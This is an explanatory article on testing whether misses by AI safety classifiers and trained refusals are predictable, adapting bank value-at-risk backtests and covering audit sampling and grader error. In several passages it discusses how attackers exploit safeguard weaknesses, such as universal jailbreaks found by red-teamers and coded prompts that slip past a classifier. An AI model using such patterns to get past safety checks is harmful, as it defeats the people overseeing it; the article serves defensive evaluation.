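# Are failures of AI safeguards predictable from information available in advance?

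## What it means for a safeguard's failures to be predictable

An AI safeguard is a mechanism meant to keep an AI system from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, rely on two kinds. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scores prompts or replies for how harmful they look and blocks those that score too high. A trained refusal is a behavior the chatbot itself learns when the developer rewards it during training for declining certain requests. Both kinds can make two types of error. A miss is a harmful request or output that the safeguard lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks.

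Every safeguard is expected to miss some harmful requests. If one in a hundred gets through, those requests might be scattered accidents that no one could have picked out in advance, or nearly all of them might be in one language, date from one week in March, or come within an hour of an earlier success. The average failure rate is the same either way, but a pattern gives the developer something to fix and an attacker something to use. Bank supervisors have faced the same question about loss forecasts since the 1990s, and much of their vocabulary applies to safeguards. Nobody seems to have published results from applying their tests to an AI safeguard, so the safeguard examples with round numbers below are invented.

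### Thresholds and promises

A classifier's score turns into a decision only when someone chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Trained refusals involve the same tradeoff but have no threshold to adjust, so developers shift the balance by changing the training.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has described how it chooses classifier thresholds. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one on prompts and one on replies. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks while false alarms stayed under fixed limits, including an increase of at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds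 of several later classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial.

These targets all concern false alarms. With a promised miss rate, the developer would instead state the largest share of harmful cases that will get through. Cunningham and colleagues report one "high-risk vulnerability" in about 198,000 attempts by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The reported figure is therefore the number of successful strategies divided by the number of queries, which is not a miss rate. A developer who wants to promise a miss rate needs some other basis for it, such as a conformal guarantee, a statistical method that sets the threshold to cap the average miss rate.

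### The standard that banks apply to loss forecasts

Banks with large trading operations forecast their losses daily, usually as value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only a stated share of days. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) gives the example of a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million, which means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a trading year of 250. Supervisors base a bank's capital requirement on this figure, so they also check it against the bank's actual losses.

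Counting breaches shows only whether the bank's $10 million figure was right on average. Suppose the bank could tell on Monday evening that Tuesday would be volatile, and that the chance of losing more than $10 million was nearer 30% than 1%. Then $10 million was the wrong figure for Tuesday, even if the year's total of breaches was right, and the bank should have raised it until the chance was back at 1%. If a forecaster always does this, nobody with the same information could have predicted the breaches that remain. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, calls this the field's golden rule: "Errors from optimal forecasts can't be forecastable." Christoffersen (1998) complained in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* that most earlier work had checked only the average, and he set out how to test whether breaches are predictable too.

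Christoffersen's method starts from the hit sequence. For a safeguard, this is the ordered record of harmful cases, with 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch. ("Hit" is the finance word for a breached forecast, so a hit is bad news.) Harmless requests stay out of it. The information set is everything that the tester allows as known before the outcome of a case, such as features of the prompt, the date and the outcomes of earlier cases. Writing p for the promised miss rate, a tester can then ask for either of two properties:

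- Unconditional coverage: P(miss) = p. Misses occur at the promised rate on average.
- Conditional coverage: P(miss | information set) = p. Misses occur at the promised rate whatever the information set says.

Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, because the average of many equal rates is that same rate. The reverse does not hold. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, gives the banking case: a forecast that ignores swings in volatility can be right over the whole period and wrong at any given time. (Writers on conformal guarantees use "conditional coverage" more narrowly, for coverage given the features of the input.)

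Here are the records of two invented safeguards, each with 20 harmful cases and a promised miss rate of 10%:

```
Scattered:  00010 00000 00010 00000
Adjacent:   00000 00011 00000 00000
```

Both records have two misses in 20 cases, exactly the promised rate. In the adjacent record, one of the two cases that followed a miss was also a miss, compared with one of the 17 that followed a catch. In the scattered record, neither of the two cases that followed a miss was a miss, compared with two of the 17 that followed a catch. Campbell describes an extreme version in which breaches of a 1% VaR always come in pairs, so after the first breach of a pair, the chance of another is 100%.

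Twenty cases prove very little. Two misses placed at random among 20 cases will be adjacent in 19 of the 190 possible arrangements, or one time in ten. Telling a real cluster from chance requires longer records and statistical tests.

Bank supervisors mostly just count breaches, and a count alone does not distinguish the two records. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the international standard for bank supervisors, four or fewer breaches in 250 days put a bank in the green zone, where its forecasting record does not increase the capital it must hold. The timing of the breaches doesn't matter, whether they fell in four different seasons or on four consecutive days. The Basel Committee's earlier *Application guidance* states that the main assumption behind the counting is that each day's outcome is independent of the others, which is in doubt for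 safeguards.

### Predictable to whom?

The scattered record may hide a pattern too. Suppose that cases 4 and 14 were the only two prompts in Welsh. A tester who looks at nothing but earlier outcomes finds nothing odd. A tester who also notes the language finds two misses in two Welsh prompts and none in the other 18, which would happen by luck once in 190 times. (That figure means something only if the tester thought of language beforehand. Anyone who tries enough features will find one that fits.)

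In an example from *CAViaR* (Engle and Manganelli, 1999), a forecaster ignores the market and draws a random number each morning, announcing an absurdly high VaR on 99% of days and an absurdly low one on the other 1%. Breaches then occur at the right rate and independently of one another, yet anyone who reads the morning's figure knows almost for certain whether there will be a breach that day. A safeguard could fail in the same way. If an operator switched off a flawless classifier for a random tenth of requests to save money, its hit sequence would look perfect for a promised failure rate of 10%, but anyone who could see the switch could predict every miss. Engle and Manganelli therefore require that breaches be uncorrelated with anything in the information set, including the forecast itself.

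Banking's tests differ mostly in what information they use, and Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) classify them this way in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*. The oldest common test uses only the number of breaches, Christoffersen's adds the previous outcome, and later ones add several previous outcomes or the forecast. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, warn that independent breaches alone do not show how much of the available information went into a forecast. A claim that a safeguard's misses are unpredictable therefore means little unless the tester states what information the test used.

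Allowing everything does not work either. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold is deterministic: the same prompt always gets the same score and the same decision. Someone who has the classifier and a prompt that they know to be harmful can predict a miss with certainty, simply by running the classifier. With that much information the probability of a miss is always 0 or 1 and never 10%, so every classifier with a promised rate of 10% fails conditional coverage. (Trained refusals differ a little. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may meet a refusal once and get an answer the next time.)

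*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) deals with the same puzzle in predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, and allows that the outcome may be fully determined. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell which are which. Then a forecast of 50% for everyone is the best that anyone can do. The paper judges a forecast against a chosen class of tests. The forecast passes if no test in the class can distinguish, beyond some small margin, the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast's probabilities. For a safeguard, this means asking whether the tester can tell the real hit sequence from coin flips at the promised rate.

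A safeguard's failures are predictable, in a modest but useful sense, if a simple model using easily obtained information available before the outcome can predict them better than a constant forecast that gives every harmful case the same chance of getting through.

A hypothetical safeguard with a promised miss rate of 10% is tested on 600 harmful prompts, 100 of which disguise the request in some kind of code. It misses 10 of the 500 plain prompts and 50 of the 100 coded ones, so its overall miss rate is exactly 10%. Forecasting a 10% chance of a miss for every prompt gives an average squared error of 0.09. Forecasting 2% for plain prompts and 50% for coded ones lowers the error to 0.058, though a fair comparison would use new prompts, since these rates come from the same 600. Spotting coded text may take only a short script and no access to the safeguard's classifier, so these misses were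 predictable in a practical sense. If the only way to identify them were to run a copy of the classifier, most testers would have to treat them as accidents, but an attacker with a copy could still predict them.

Unpredictable misses do not make a safeguard good, either. A safeguard that randomly blocked 90% of all requests, harmful or harmless, would have perfect conditional coverage at 10% if nobody could predict which requests it would block, but it would be useless. Dimitriadis and Puke found a milder case in real data when they compared three VaR forecasts for S&P stock index futures from 2008 to 2022. Only one forecast passed their calibration test, which checks each forecast against outcomes given the forecast itself, and it was the least accurate overall.

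### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

A bank learns its profit or loss every day, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts any day with a missing figure as a breach. A safeguard's developer learns that a harmful request got through only if someone later reads the exchange and recognises the failure. If developers applied the same rule and counted every unlabelled exchange as a miss, nearly all traffic would be misses. In practice, the hit sequence covers only the cases that someone has labelled.

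Banks also know how many chances for a breach there were, because each of the 250 trading days is one chance. Nobody knows how many harmful requests a chatbot receives. If a team finds five misses in a month, the miss rate is 10% if there were 50 harmful attempts and 0.1% if there were 5,000. The share of traffic that a classifier flags does not show how many requests were harmful. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report could be almost any mix of catches and false alarms.

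The most important difference is probably that an opponent picks the cases. Attackers look for whatever gets past a particular safeguard, whereas market prices do not normally move in order to breach one bank's forecast. Cunningham and colleagues assume that new attacks will follow when old ones stop working. Their red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that defeat a safeguard on most questions in a domain. Four attacks on an older system succeeded on all eight test questions, after 27 hours of work on average, while one attack on its replacement did so, after 100 hours. Someone who has spent 100 hours on an attack will presumably use it more than once, so a long run of catches may well end in a burst of misses, much like the adjacent record above.

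Any pattern in the failures also does more harm when an opponent can exploit it. A bank whose breaches cluster holds too little capital for a while. But an attacker who works out that coded prompts get through half the time can send only those, and the 10% average then no longer applies to the prompts the safeguard receives.

Even so, the misses on coded prompts in the invented example do not contradict what the developer promised. VaR is by definition a statement about each day given what the bank knew, so predictable breaches show that the forecast was wrong. Developers of safeguards rarely promise that much. If they state a miss rate at all, it is usually an average over some collection of cases, and 60 misses in 600 exactly matches a stated average of 10%. A failed test of conditional coverage exposes a weakness that the developer can often address, for instance with a lower threshold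 for coded text. It does not show that the stated average was false, though it may be a good reason to ask for a stronger promise.

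## Building a record of misses that can be tested

Unlike a bank, a developer has to construct the hit sequence from chat logs, and several choices in that process can create or hide a pattern in the misses. The developer should make these choices before looking at the results, just as a tester should choose features beforehand.

### What counts as one case

Misses could be counted by prompt, by conversation or by account. Prompts are the easiest to count, but many mean nothing on their own. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined some of the apparent misses of a small safety classifier they had built. These included "Yes, that is the one" and "Are you doing well today?", which are labelled unsafe in the public benchmark Aegis 2.0. The labels were based on the full conversations, but the classifier saw only these prompts.

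Some abuse can be detected only by looking across conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic. The tool found many accounts making a large number of requests for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination between accounts did. A record with one entry per conversation would show no violation in this case.

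The meaning of a promised miss rate also depends on whether misses are counted by prompt, conversation or account. If a safeguard misses 1% of harmful prompts and the misses are independent, someone who sends 20 harmful prompts in one conversation has an 18% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99²⁰). It makes sense to count misses in the unit used in the promise, and to keep conversation and account identifiers so that testers can regroup the cases later.

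The developer must also decide whether to judge the request or the reply. If a classifier lets a harmful prompt through and the chatbot refuses it, that is a miss for the classifier but not for the system as a whole. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how far the two judgments differ. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and had another model judge whether each reply went along with a malicious request. The prompt's original label matched the verdict on the reply in only 50.46% of 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. In a sample of 1,050 pairs that two people also labelled, the match was 62.8%.

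Most of the mismatches were prompts labelled malicious that got safe replies. But about five in six of the prompts labelled malicious came from collections where the label means prompt injection, an attempt to override a chatbot's instructions, which may not involve a request for anything harmful. The differences between models are better evidence that the prompt alone doesn't determine whether an exchange is harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven, so for most of these prompts the outcome depended on which model replied.

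### Which harmful cases, and in what order

Someone has to decide which harmful cases belong in the hit sequence. The pool is whatever harmful requests people happened to send in live traffic, or whatever a benchmark's builders chose to include. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) started from about 12,000 prompts and kept those that had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 models. Within each type of harm, it then favored the prompts that most models had answered safely, and two people made the final choice of 264. This is a reasonable way to find prompts where an attack could make a difference, but because earlier misses helped decide which prompts got in, the miss rate on them is weak evidence of the miss rate on other prompts. The benchmark also rewrites the same 264 prompts for different attacks, and a tester who treats the rewrites as unrelated cases will overstate how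 much evidence there is.

Requests are naturally ordered by when they arrived, but the prompts in a benchmark are ordered only by their position in a file. For example, the invented safeguard from the previous section missed 10 of 500 plain prompts and 50 of 100 coded ones. If the file lists the coded prompts last, about 40% of the misses will be followed immediately by another miss. Shuffling the file lowers that figure to about 10%, the same as the overall miss rate, without changing which prompts the safeguard misses.

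Shuffled benchmark data can't show whether a safeguard's misses cluster in time in real use. Misses come in bursts when an attacker repeats what worked or a faulty update stays live for two days. The MLCommons benchmark sends each prompt as a separate exchange, with no history and no attacker adjusting to the results. Such data can still show whether misses depend on the prompt's language or topic.

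### The promised rate and the dates

The promised rate must use the same unit and cover the same pool as the record. If the developer never promised a rate, a tester can still check whether the misses are evenly spread around their own average, but not whether that average is too high. The record should also include the version of the safeguard that handled each case, since the developer may promise a new rate when the threshold changes.

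Each piece of information needs a date too, because the information set may include only what was known before the outcome. Here is part of an invented entry for a miss on 3 March:

| Information | Value | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard version | 2.1 | Before the request |
| Language of the prompt | Welsh | 3 March, 14:02, with the request |
| Length of the reply | 900 words | 3 March, 14:03, after the reply |
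| Reviewer's verdict | Harmful | 17 March |
| Account banned | Yes | 18 March |

A model that used the last row would predict misses very well, because the developer bans accounts after discovering misses, but it would have been useless on 3 March, before any ban. Reply length is a less obvious problem. Refusals tend to be short, so a long reply predicts a miss mainly because it is the miss. Reply length is fair to use in a classifier that reads the finished reply before the user sees it, but not in one that screens prompts, because the reply doesn't exist yet.

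Part of a reply may be enough to recognise a harmful exchange. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers to recognise such exchanges, then showed them only the beginning of each reply. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on full replies. So if a safeguard can stop a reply midway, the opening sentences should count as information available in advance.

Earlier outcomes also have two dates, because the attacker and the developer may learn of them at different times. The developer learned of this miss on 17 March, so it could not have helped the developer forecast anything on 4 March. The attacker knew of it at 14:03. A tester needs both dates to check whether one miss makes the next more likely, because the answer may differ between the developer and the attacker.

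### Misses that never enter the record

Reviewers usually read the cases a safeguard flagged. Each of these is either a catch or a false alarm, so a developer who reviews nothing else will record no misses, however many there are. The misses are among the requests the safeguard let through, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes in proposing a way to estimate a safety classifier's errors.

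Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example, which *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) uses, comes from bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if it releases them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual corrections for biased samples often fail here. Those corrections typically give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, which doesn't help if nobody labels any of the cases that the safeguard let through. A few such labels may not be enough either. If reviewers picked those cases on an unrecorded hunch, nobody can adjust for it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out this problem formally.

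*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example from outside AI safety of how checking only the cases a model flags can hide its misses. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The text of the postings supported its "remote" labels about 95% of the time, so a check of only those postings would have been reassuring. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It missed more of those with long postings (63% of the longest, compared with 45% of the shortest), apparently because a long posting may mention remote work only once.

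Safety researchers also sometimes check only the replies that a grader has flagged. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from models under attack, all of which an automated grader had already called harmful. They agreed with the grader on 1,437 of them, or 22%. This is useful evidence about the grader's false alarms, but it doesn't show how many harmful replies the grader missed, because nobody labelled the replies it cleared. The researchers explain that most attack attempts fail, so labelling those replies would have used up their budget on obvious refusals.

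User reports don't fill the gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) points out that people do not report content they were looking for. Someone who has just talked a chatbot into helping with a crime is especially unlikely to report it.

### Auditing the traffic that passed

The remedy is to read a random sample of the traffic that the safeguard did not flag. *Clio* describes an early version of this at Anthropic, in which a model scored a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were and staff compared the scores with the safety classifiers' flags. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme content, and 31% of those in a group of unconstrained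 role-play on sensitive themes. This suggests that the misses were concentrated in particular topics, though the comparison assumes the model's scores were correct, and some conversations in those groups may not have broken a rule.

Harmful exchanges are rare, so a plain random sample yields mostly harmless ones. Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily, as long as they know each case's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. Meta does this when it estimates how often people on its platforms see forbidden content. Dobi and colleagues do it daily at Pinterest, where an item's chance of selection rises with its views and a model's risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero. Violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used the risk score as in samples based on views alone.

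To correct for the uneven sampling, the auditor counts each sampled case as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a safeguard let through a million exchanges in a week, and a cheap risk score marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of the suspicious exchanges and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They also read 500 of the 5,000 exchanges that the safeguard flagged. All the numbers are invented:

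| Group | Exchanges | Read | Found harmful | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 misses |
| Passed, other | 990,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 990 | 1,980 misses |
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 catches |

The reviewers found 52 misses and 400 catches, an unweighted miss rate of 11.5%. With the weights, the estimate is 2,480 misses and 4,000 catches, or 38%. A developer who had promised 10% would draw very different conclusions from the two rates. The weights also change the estimate of where misses occur. Of the 52 misses that reviewers found, 50 were in suspicious traffic, but about 80% of the estimated total lies outside it.

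The estimate is very uncertain because 1,980 of the misses are extrapolated from two readings. A 95% interval for that group alone runs from about 240 to 7,100 misses, which puts the overall miss rate between about 16% and 66%. Farahat had the same problem with job postings, where one reading could represent 300 records. Sampling suspicious traffic even more heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the fourth power of the risk score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected received very large weights when they were.

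Thin sampling also makes it hard to see whether misses come in bursts. If auditors read one exchange in 990, two misses a minute apart will almost never both enter the record. To look for bursts, auditors could instead pick accounts or hours at random and read every exchange in them.

### When the grader is wrong

A person, or more often another language model, has to judge which of the sampled exchanges were harmful, and even a low error rate can add many false misses to the record. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful exchanges that a safeguard let through. If the grader recognises all 100 harmful exchanges but wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones harmful, it records 200 misses, half of which are false.

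If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula, from epidemiology, corrects the total:

true share = (recorded share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here the recorded share is 200 in 10,100, or 1.98%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.99 gives 0.99%, which is the correct 100 in 10,100. But we can't tell from the formula which 100 of the 200 recorded misses are real, and we need to know that to test for patterns.

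If the false misses are spread evenly, they blur any real pattern. If they depend on the topic, they create one. Suppose the safeguard also caught 900 harmful requests, so its true miss rate is 10%, and that this rate is the same for computer security as for everything else. The grader, however, is jumpy about security, and 90 of its 100 mistakes are on harmless security questions:

| Topic | Real misses | False misses | Catches | True miss rate | Recorded miss rate |
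|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% | 53% |
| Everything else | 90 | 10 | 810 | 10% | 11% |

The safeguard appears to let through half of all harmful security requests, but only because of the grader's errors. If harmless security questions surge after news of a software flaw, the record will also show a burst of misses that week.

Graders do seem to be uneven in this way. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, their accuracy varied with the topic, the attack and the model under attack, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that their consistency varies too. The MLCommons benchmark tested its grader on 859 replies that people had labelled. The grader cleared 16.4% of the harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, yet the benchmark reports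 18.65% as unsafe under attack. The grader's error rates on the benchmark as a whole must therefore be different, and putting the rates from the labelled replies into the formula would give a negative number of unsafe replies. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring their grader's errors on a random subsample of the same audit.

A grader can also err by overlooking harm. The grader in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in the work of AI agents that carry out transactions, and it reported no defects in one dataset. With a grader that weak, a recorded rate near zero is almost no evidence about the true rate.

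Having people reread every recorded miss takes little work when there are only 200, and it would remove most of the false ones, but people also disagree with each other. The two annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues marked 161 and 103 of the same 1,050 exchanges as harmful. If one of them reviewed on weekdays and the other on weekends, the record would show a weekly cycle caused by the reviewers. Assigning cases at random prevents that. Reviewers also shouldn't know what the safeguard decided, because it could influence their judgment. Farahat found that a reader's judgments about remote work varied with pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the job's salary as when it was hidden, though the difference was not conclusive.

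Existing benchmarks also have labelling problems. Zaratiana and colleagues judged many of the apparent misses by their classifier, GLiGuard, to be reasonable decisions. The benchmarks label as harmful questions about how to "wipe out the competition" and how to avoid getting involved in illegal gambling, and a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number. In one benchmark, all the misses the researchers examined were personal accounts of injury or self-harm. The researchers examined only some of the errors, don't report how many, and had an interest in defending their own classifier. They also found real misses, mostly harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. Even so, a tester who trusted the labels might conclude that GLiGuard is weak on very short prompts, when some of those apparent misses are fragments that nobody could classify.

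### Verdicts that send the case to a human

Some safeguards have a third option besides allowing and blocking. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents can execute an action, refuse it or ask a person. Suppose such a safeguard faces 200 harmful cases, blocks 170, allows 10 and refers 20 to a person. The miss rate is 5% if only the allowed cases count as misses, and 15% if the referred cases count too. The safeguard would therefore meet a promised limit of 10% under the first definition but not the second.

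If someone reviews the referrals and the record includes their decisions, those decisions settle the outcome for the system as a whole. When there is no such record, as is often the case, the tester should choose the main definition before the analysis and report the results under both definitions, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) does for safeguards on agents' actions. Referrals may also cluster in particular topics or weeks, so the definition can affect the apparent pattern of misses as well as their number.

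## Testing the number of misses and the gaps between them

Even without the prompts, the hit sequence can show whether there are more misses than the developer promised and whether they come too close together. The tests for this come from banking and count every case equally, so they suit a complete run of labelled cases, in order of arrival, better than an audit in which one reading represents 990 exchanges.

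The main example below is an invented safeguard with a promised miss rate of 2%. It has received 1,000 harmful prompts and missed 20 of them.

### The miss rate

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the standard test of whether breaches occur at the promised rate. It compares how well the promised rate explains the record with how well the best-fitting rate does. If misses are independent and each harmful case gets through with probability q, then a particular record with x misses in n cases has probability

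```
L(q) = q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)
```

This is the likelihood of q, and it is highest when q equals x/n, the observed miss rate. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, where p is the promised rate:

```
rate statistic = 2 × [ln L(x/n) − ln L(p)]
```

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the promised rate, and it grows as the observed rate moves further above or below it. If the promised rate is correct and the record is long, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A tester using the 5% level therefore rejects the promised rate when the statistic is above 3.84.

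In the example, 20 misses in 1,000 cases is exactly 2%, so the statistic is 0, the best possible result. But the test is fairly easy to pass. Any number of misses from 12 to 29 would have passed, and a safeguard with a true miss rate of 2.5% would usually pass too.

The test also rejects a safeguard with 11 misses or fewer, which makes little sense when the promise sets only a maximum. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, recommend one-sided tests for people mainly worried about too many breaches, and found that these tests detect an excess more often. If the tester counts only an excess as a failure, the 5% cut-off drops to 2.71, and the example safeguard would fail at 28 misses instead of 30.

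### Adjacent misses

Christoffersen's test of independence, from the same 1998 paper that defined conditional coverage, sorts cases by their own outcome and the outcome just before. The first case has no predecessor, which leaves 999. In the example they divide like this:

| Previous case | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | n00 = 967 | n01 = 12 | 1.2% |
| Missed | n10 = 12 | n11 = 8 | 40% |

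The test models the record as a first-order Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss may depend on the previous outcome but on nothing earlier. The chain has two miss rates, π01 after a catch and π11 after a miss, and its likelihood is

```
L(π01, π11) = (1 − π01)^n00 × π01^n01 × (1 − π11)^n10 × π11^n11
```

The best-fitting rates are the ones in the table, 12/979 and 8/20. If misses are independent, a single rate should do about as well, and the best single rate is 20/999. The test compares the two fits:

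```
two rates:  967 ln(967/979) + 12 ln(12/979) + 12 ln(12/20) + 8 ln(8/20) = −78.2
one rate:   979 ln(979/999) + 20 ln(20/999)                             = −98.0
independence statistic = 2 × (98.0 − 78.2) = 39.6
```

The cut-off is again 3.84, so the safeguard fails the test by a wide margin. Twenty misses placed at random among 1,000 cases would produce 0.4 adjacent pairs on average, and this record has eight. The safeguard would have passed with two pairs, which give a statistic of 3.5, but not with three, which give 7.6.

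On average, the safeguard misses at exactly the promised rate, but the case after a miss gets through 40% of the time, 20 times that rate. A developer who had run only Kupiec's test would have reported that the safeguard performed exactly as promised.

The result does not show why the breaches cluster. Ziggel and colleagues point out that breaches also cluster when their probability changes over time, even if no breach makes another more likely.

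A tester can also check both properties at once by comparing the two-rate chain directly with the promised rate. The single best-fitting rate lies between the two, so the comparison splits into two steps:

```
ln L(π01, π11) − ln L(p) = [ln L(π01, π11) − ln L(π)] + [ln L(π) − ln L(p)]
```

Here π is the single best-fitting rate. Doubling both sides shows that the joint statistic is the sum of the independence statistic and the rate statistic. The sum is exact only if the rate test also leaves out the first case, but leaving it out makes no visible difference here. The promise now fixes two rates instead of one, so the statistic has two degrees of freedom and the 5% cut-off rises to 5.99. The example's joint statistic is 0 + 39.6 = 39.6, so it fails the test.

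The higher cut-off makes the joint test slightly worse at finding a single fault. Campbell describes a 5% VaR model whose breaches occur at the right average rate but cluster, with a 20% chance of a breach after a previous breach and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of data, the independence test detects this clustering 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. The independence test is therefore the better choice for a tester who mainly suspects clustering, and it also works when the developer has not promised a rate.

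### Longer gaps

Christoffersen's test compares each case only with the one before it, so it can miss clusters in which no two breaches are adjacent. Danielsson (2025), in *Backtesting And Stresstesting*, gives the example of breaches on days 1, 3, 5 and 7.

Suppose the example safeguard's 20 misses came in ten pairs, with one catch between the two misses in each pair, and the pairs were far from each other and from both ends of the record. Then n11 is 0, the independence statistic is only 0.8, and the safeguard passes. A pattern like this is likely on a busy service, because other people's harmful requests arrive between one attacker's attempts.

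Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, fixes this with a small change to the test. Instead of sorting cases by whether the previous case was a miss, his generalized Markov test sorts them by whether any of the previous k cases was. The formula and the cut-off stay the same. With k = 5, the record of ten pairs divides as follows:

| Previous five cases | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
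| No miss | 915 | 10 | 1.1% |
| At least one miss | 60 | 10 | 14% |

The statistic is now 28.0, far above 3.84. The table covers 995 cases because the first five serve only as history.

The tester has to choose k. If k is too small, the test can't detect patterns at longer gaps. If it is too large, the test groups the cases just after a miss with many ordinary ones, which can hide a difference between them. Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20 trading days, or a week, two weeks and a month. Safeguard traffic has no such natural units, so the tester should fix k in advance, perhaps from the number of harmful requests that usually arrive in an hour. Pajhede's more flexible version, the Markov duration test, allows a separate miss rate for each distance from the last miss up to k. It requires estimating k + 1 rates, so it needs many more misses.

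Duration tests use the gaps themselves and need no choice of k. If every harmful case has the same chance p of getting through, the number of cases D from one miss to the next follows a geometric distribution:

```
P(D = d) = (1 − p)^(d − 1) × p
```

At a miss rate of 2%, the average gap between misses is 50 cases, and only 4% of gaps are one or two cases long. But in the record of ten pairs, ten of the 19 gaps are exactly two cases long.

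The same idea can be expressed in terms of the hazard, the chance that the next case is a miss given the time D since the last one. If misses are independent, the hazard is always p. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2004) tests this against a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to D^(b − 1) and is constant when b is 1. If b is below 1, a miss becomes less likely as time passes since the last one, so misses cluster. The record usually starts and ends partway through a gap, so the test treats the observed lengths of those two gaps as minimums.

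The Weibull distribution treats gaps as continuous, but days and prompts are counted in whole numbers. Haas's *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk* replaces the Weibull with a discrete version, and *Backtesting value-at-risk*, by Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues, tests the gaps directly against the geometric distribution.

In simulations of bank losses, tests that look further back usually detect bad forecasts more often. Campbell cites a setting from Christoffersen and Pelletier's work in which the duration test detected a bad forecast 46% of the time and the Markov test 28%. Małecka also found that duration tests performed better than the Markov test. In Pajhede's simulations with 1,000 days of data, looking back ten days instead of one roughly doubled the share of bad forecasts that the joint test rejected.

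None of these tests is designed for regular cycles. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, studied within-day returns on futures for the FTSE 100, a British share index. They found the Markov approach inappropriate when volatility follows a periodic pattern, and used a regression instead. A safeguard's failures could follow a similar cycle if, for example, harmful prompts in one language arrive mostly at night.

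### Records with few misses

A safeguard with a true miss rate of 1% would still show no misses in 300 harmful cases 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A tester who sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, after zero misses in n cases the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so supporting a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. A record with no misses also can't show whether misses cluster.

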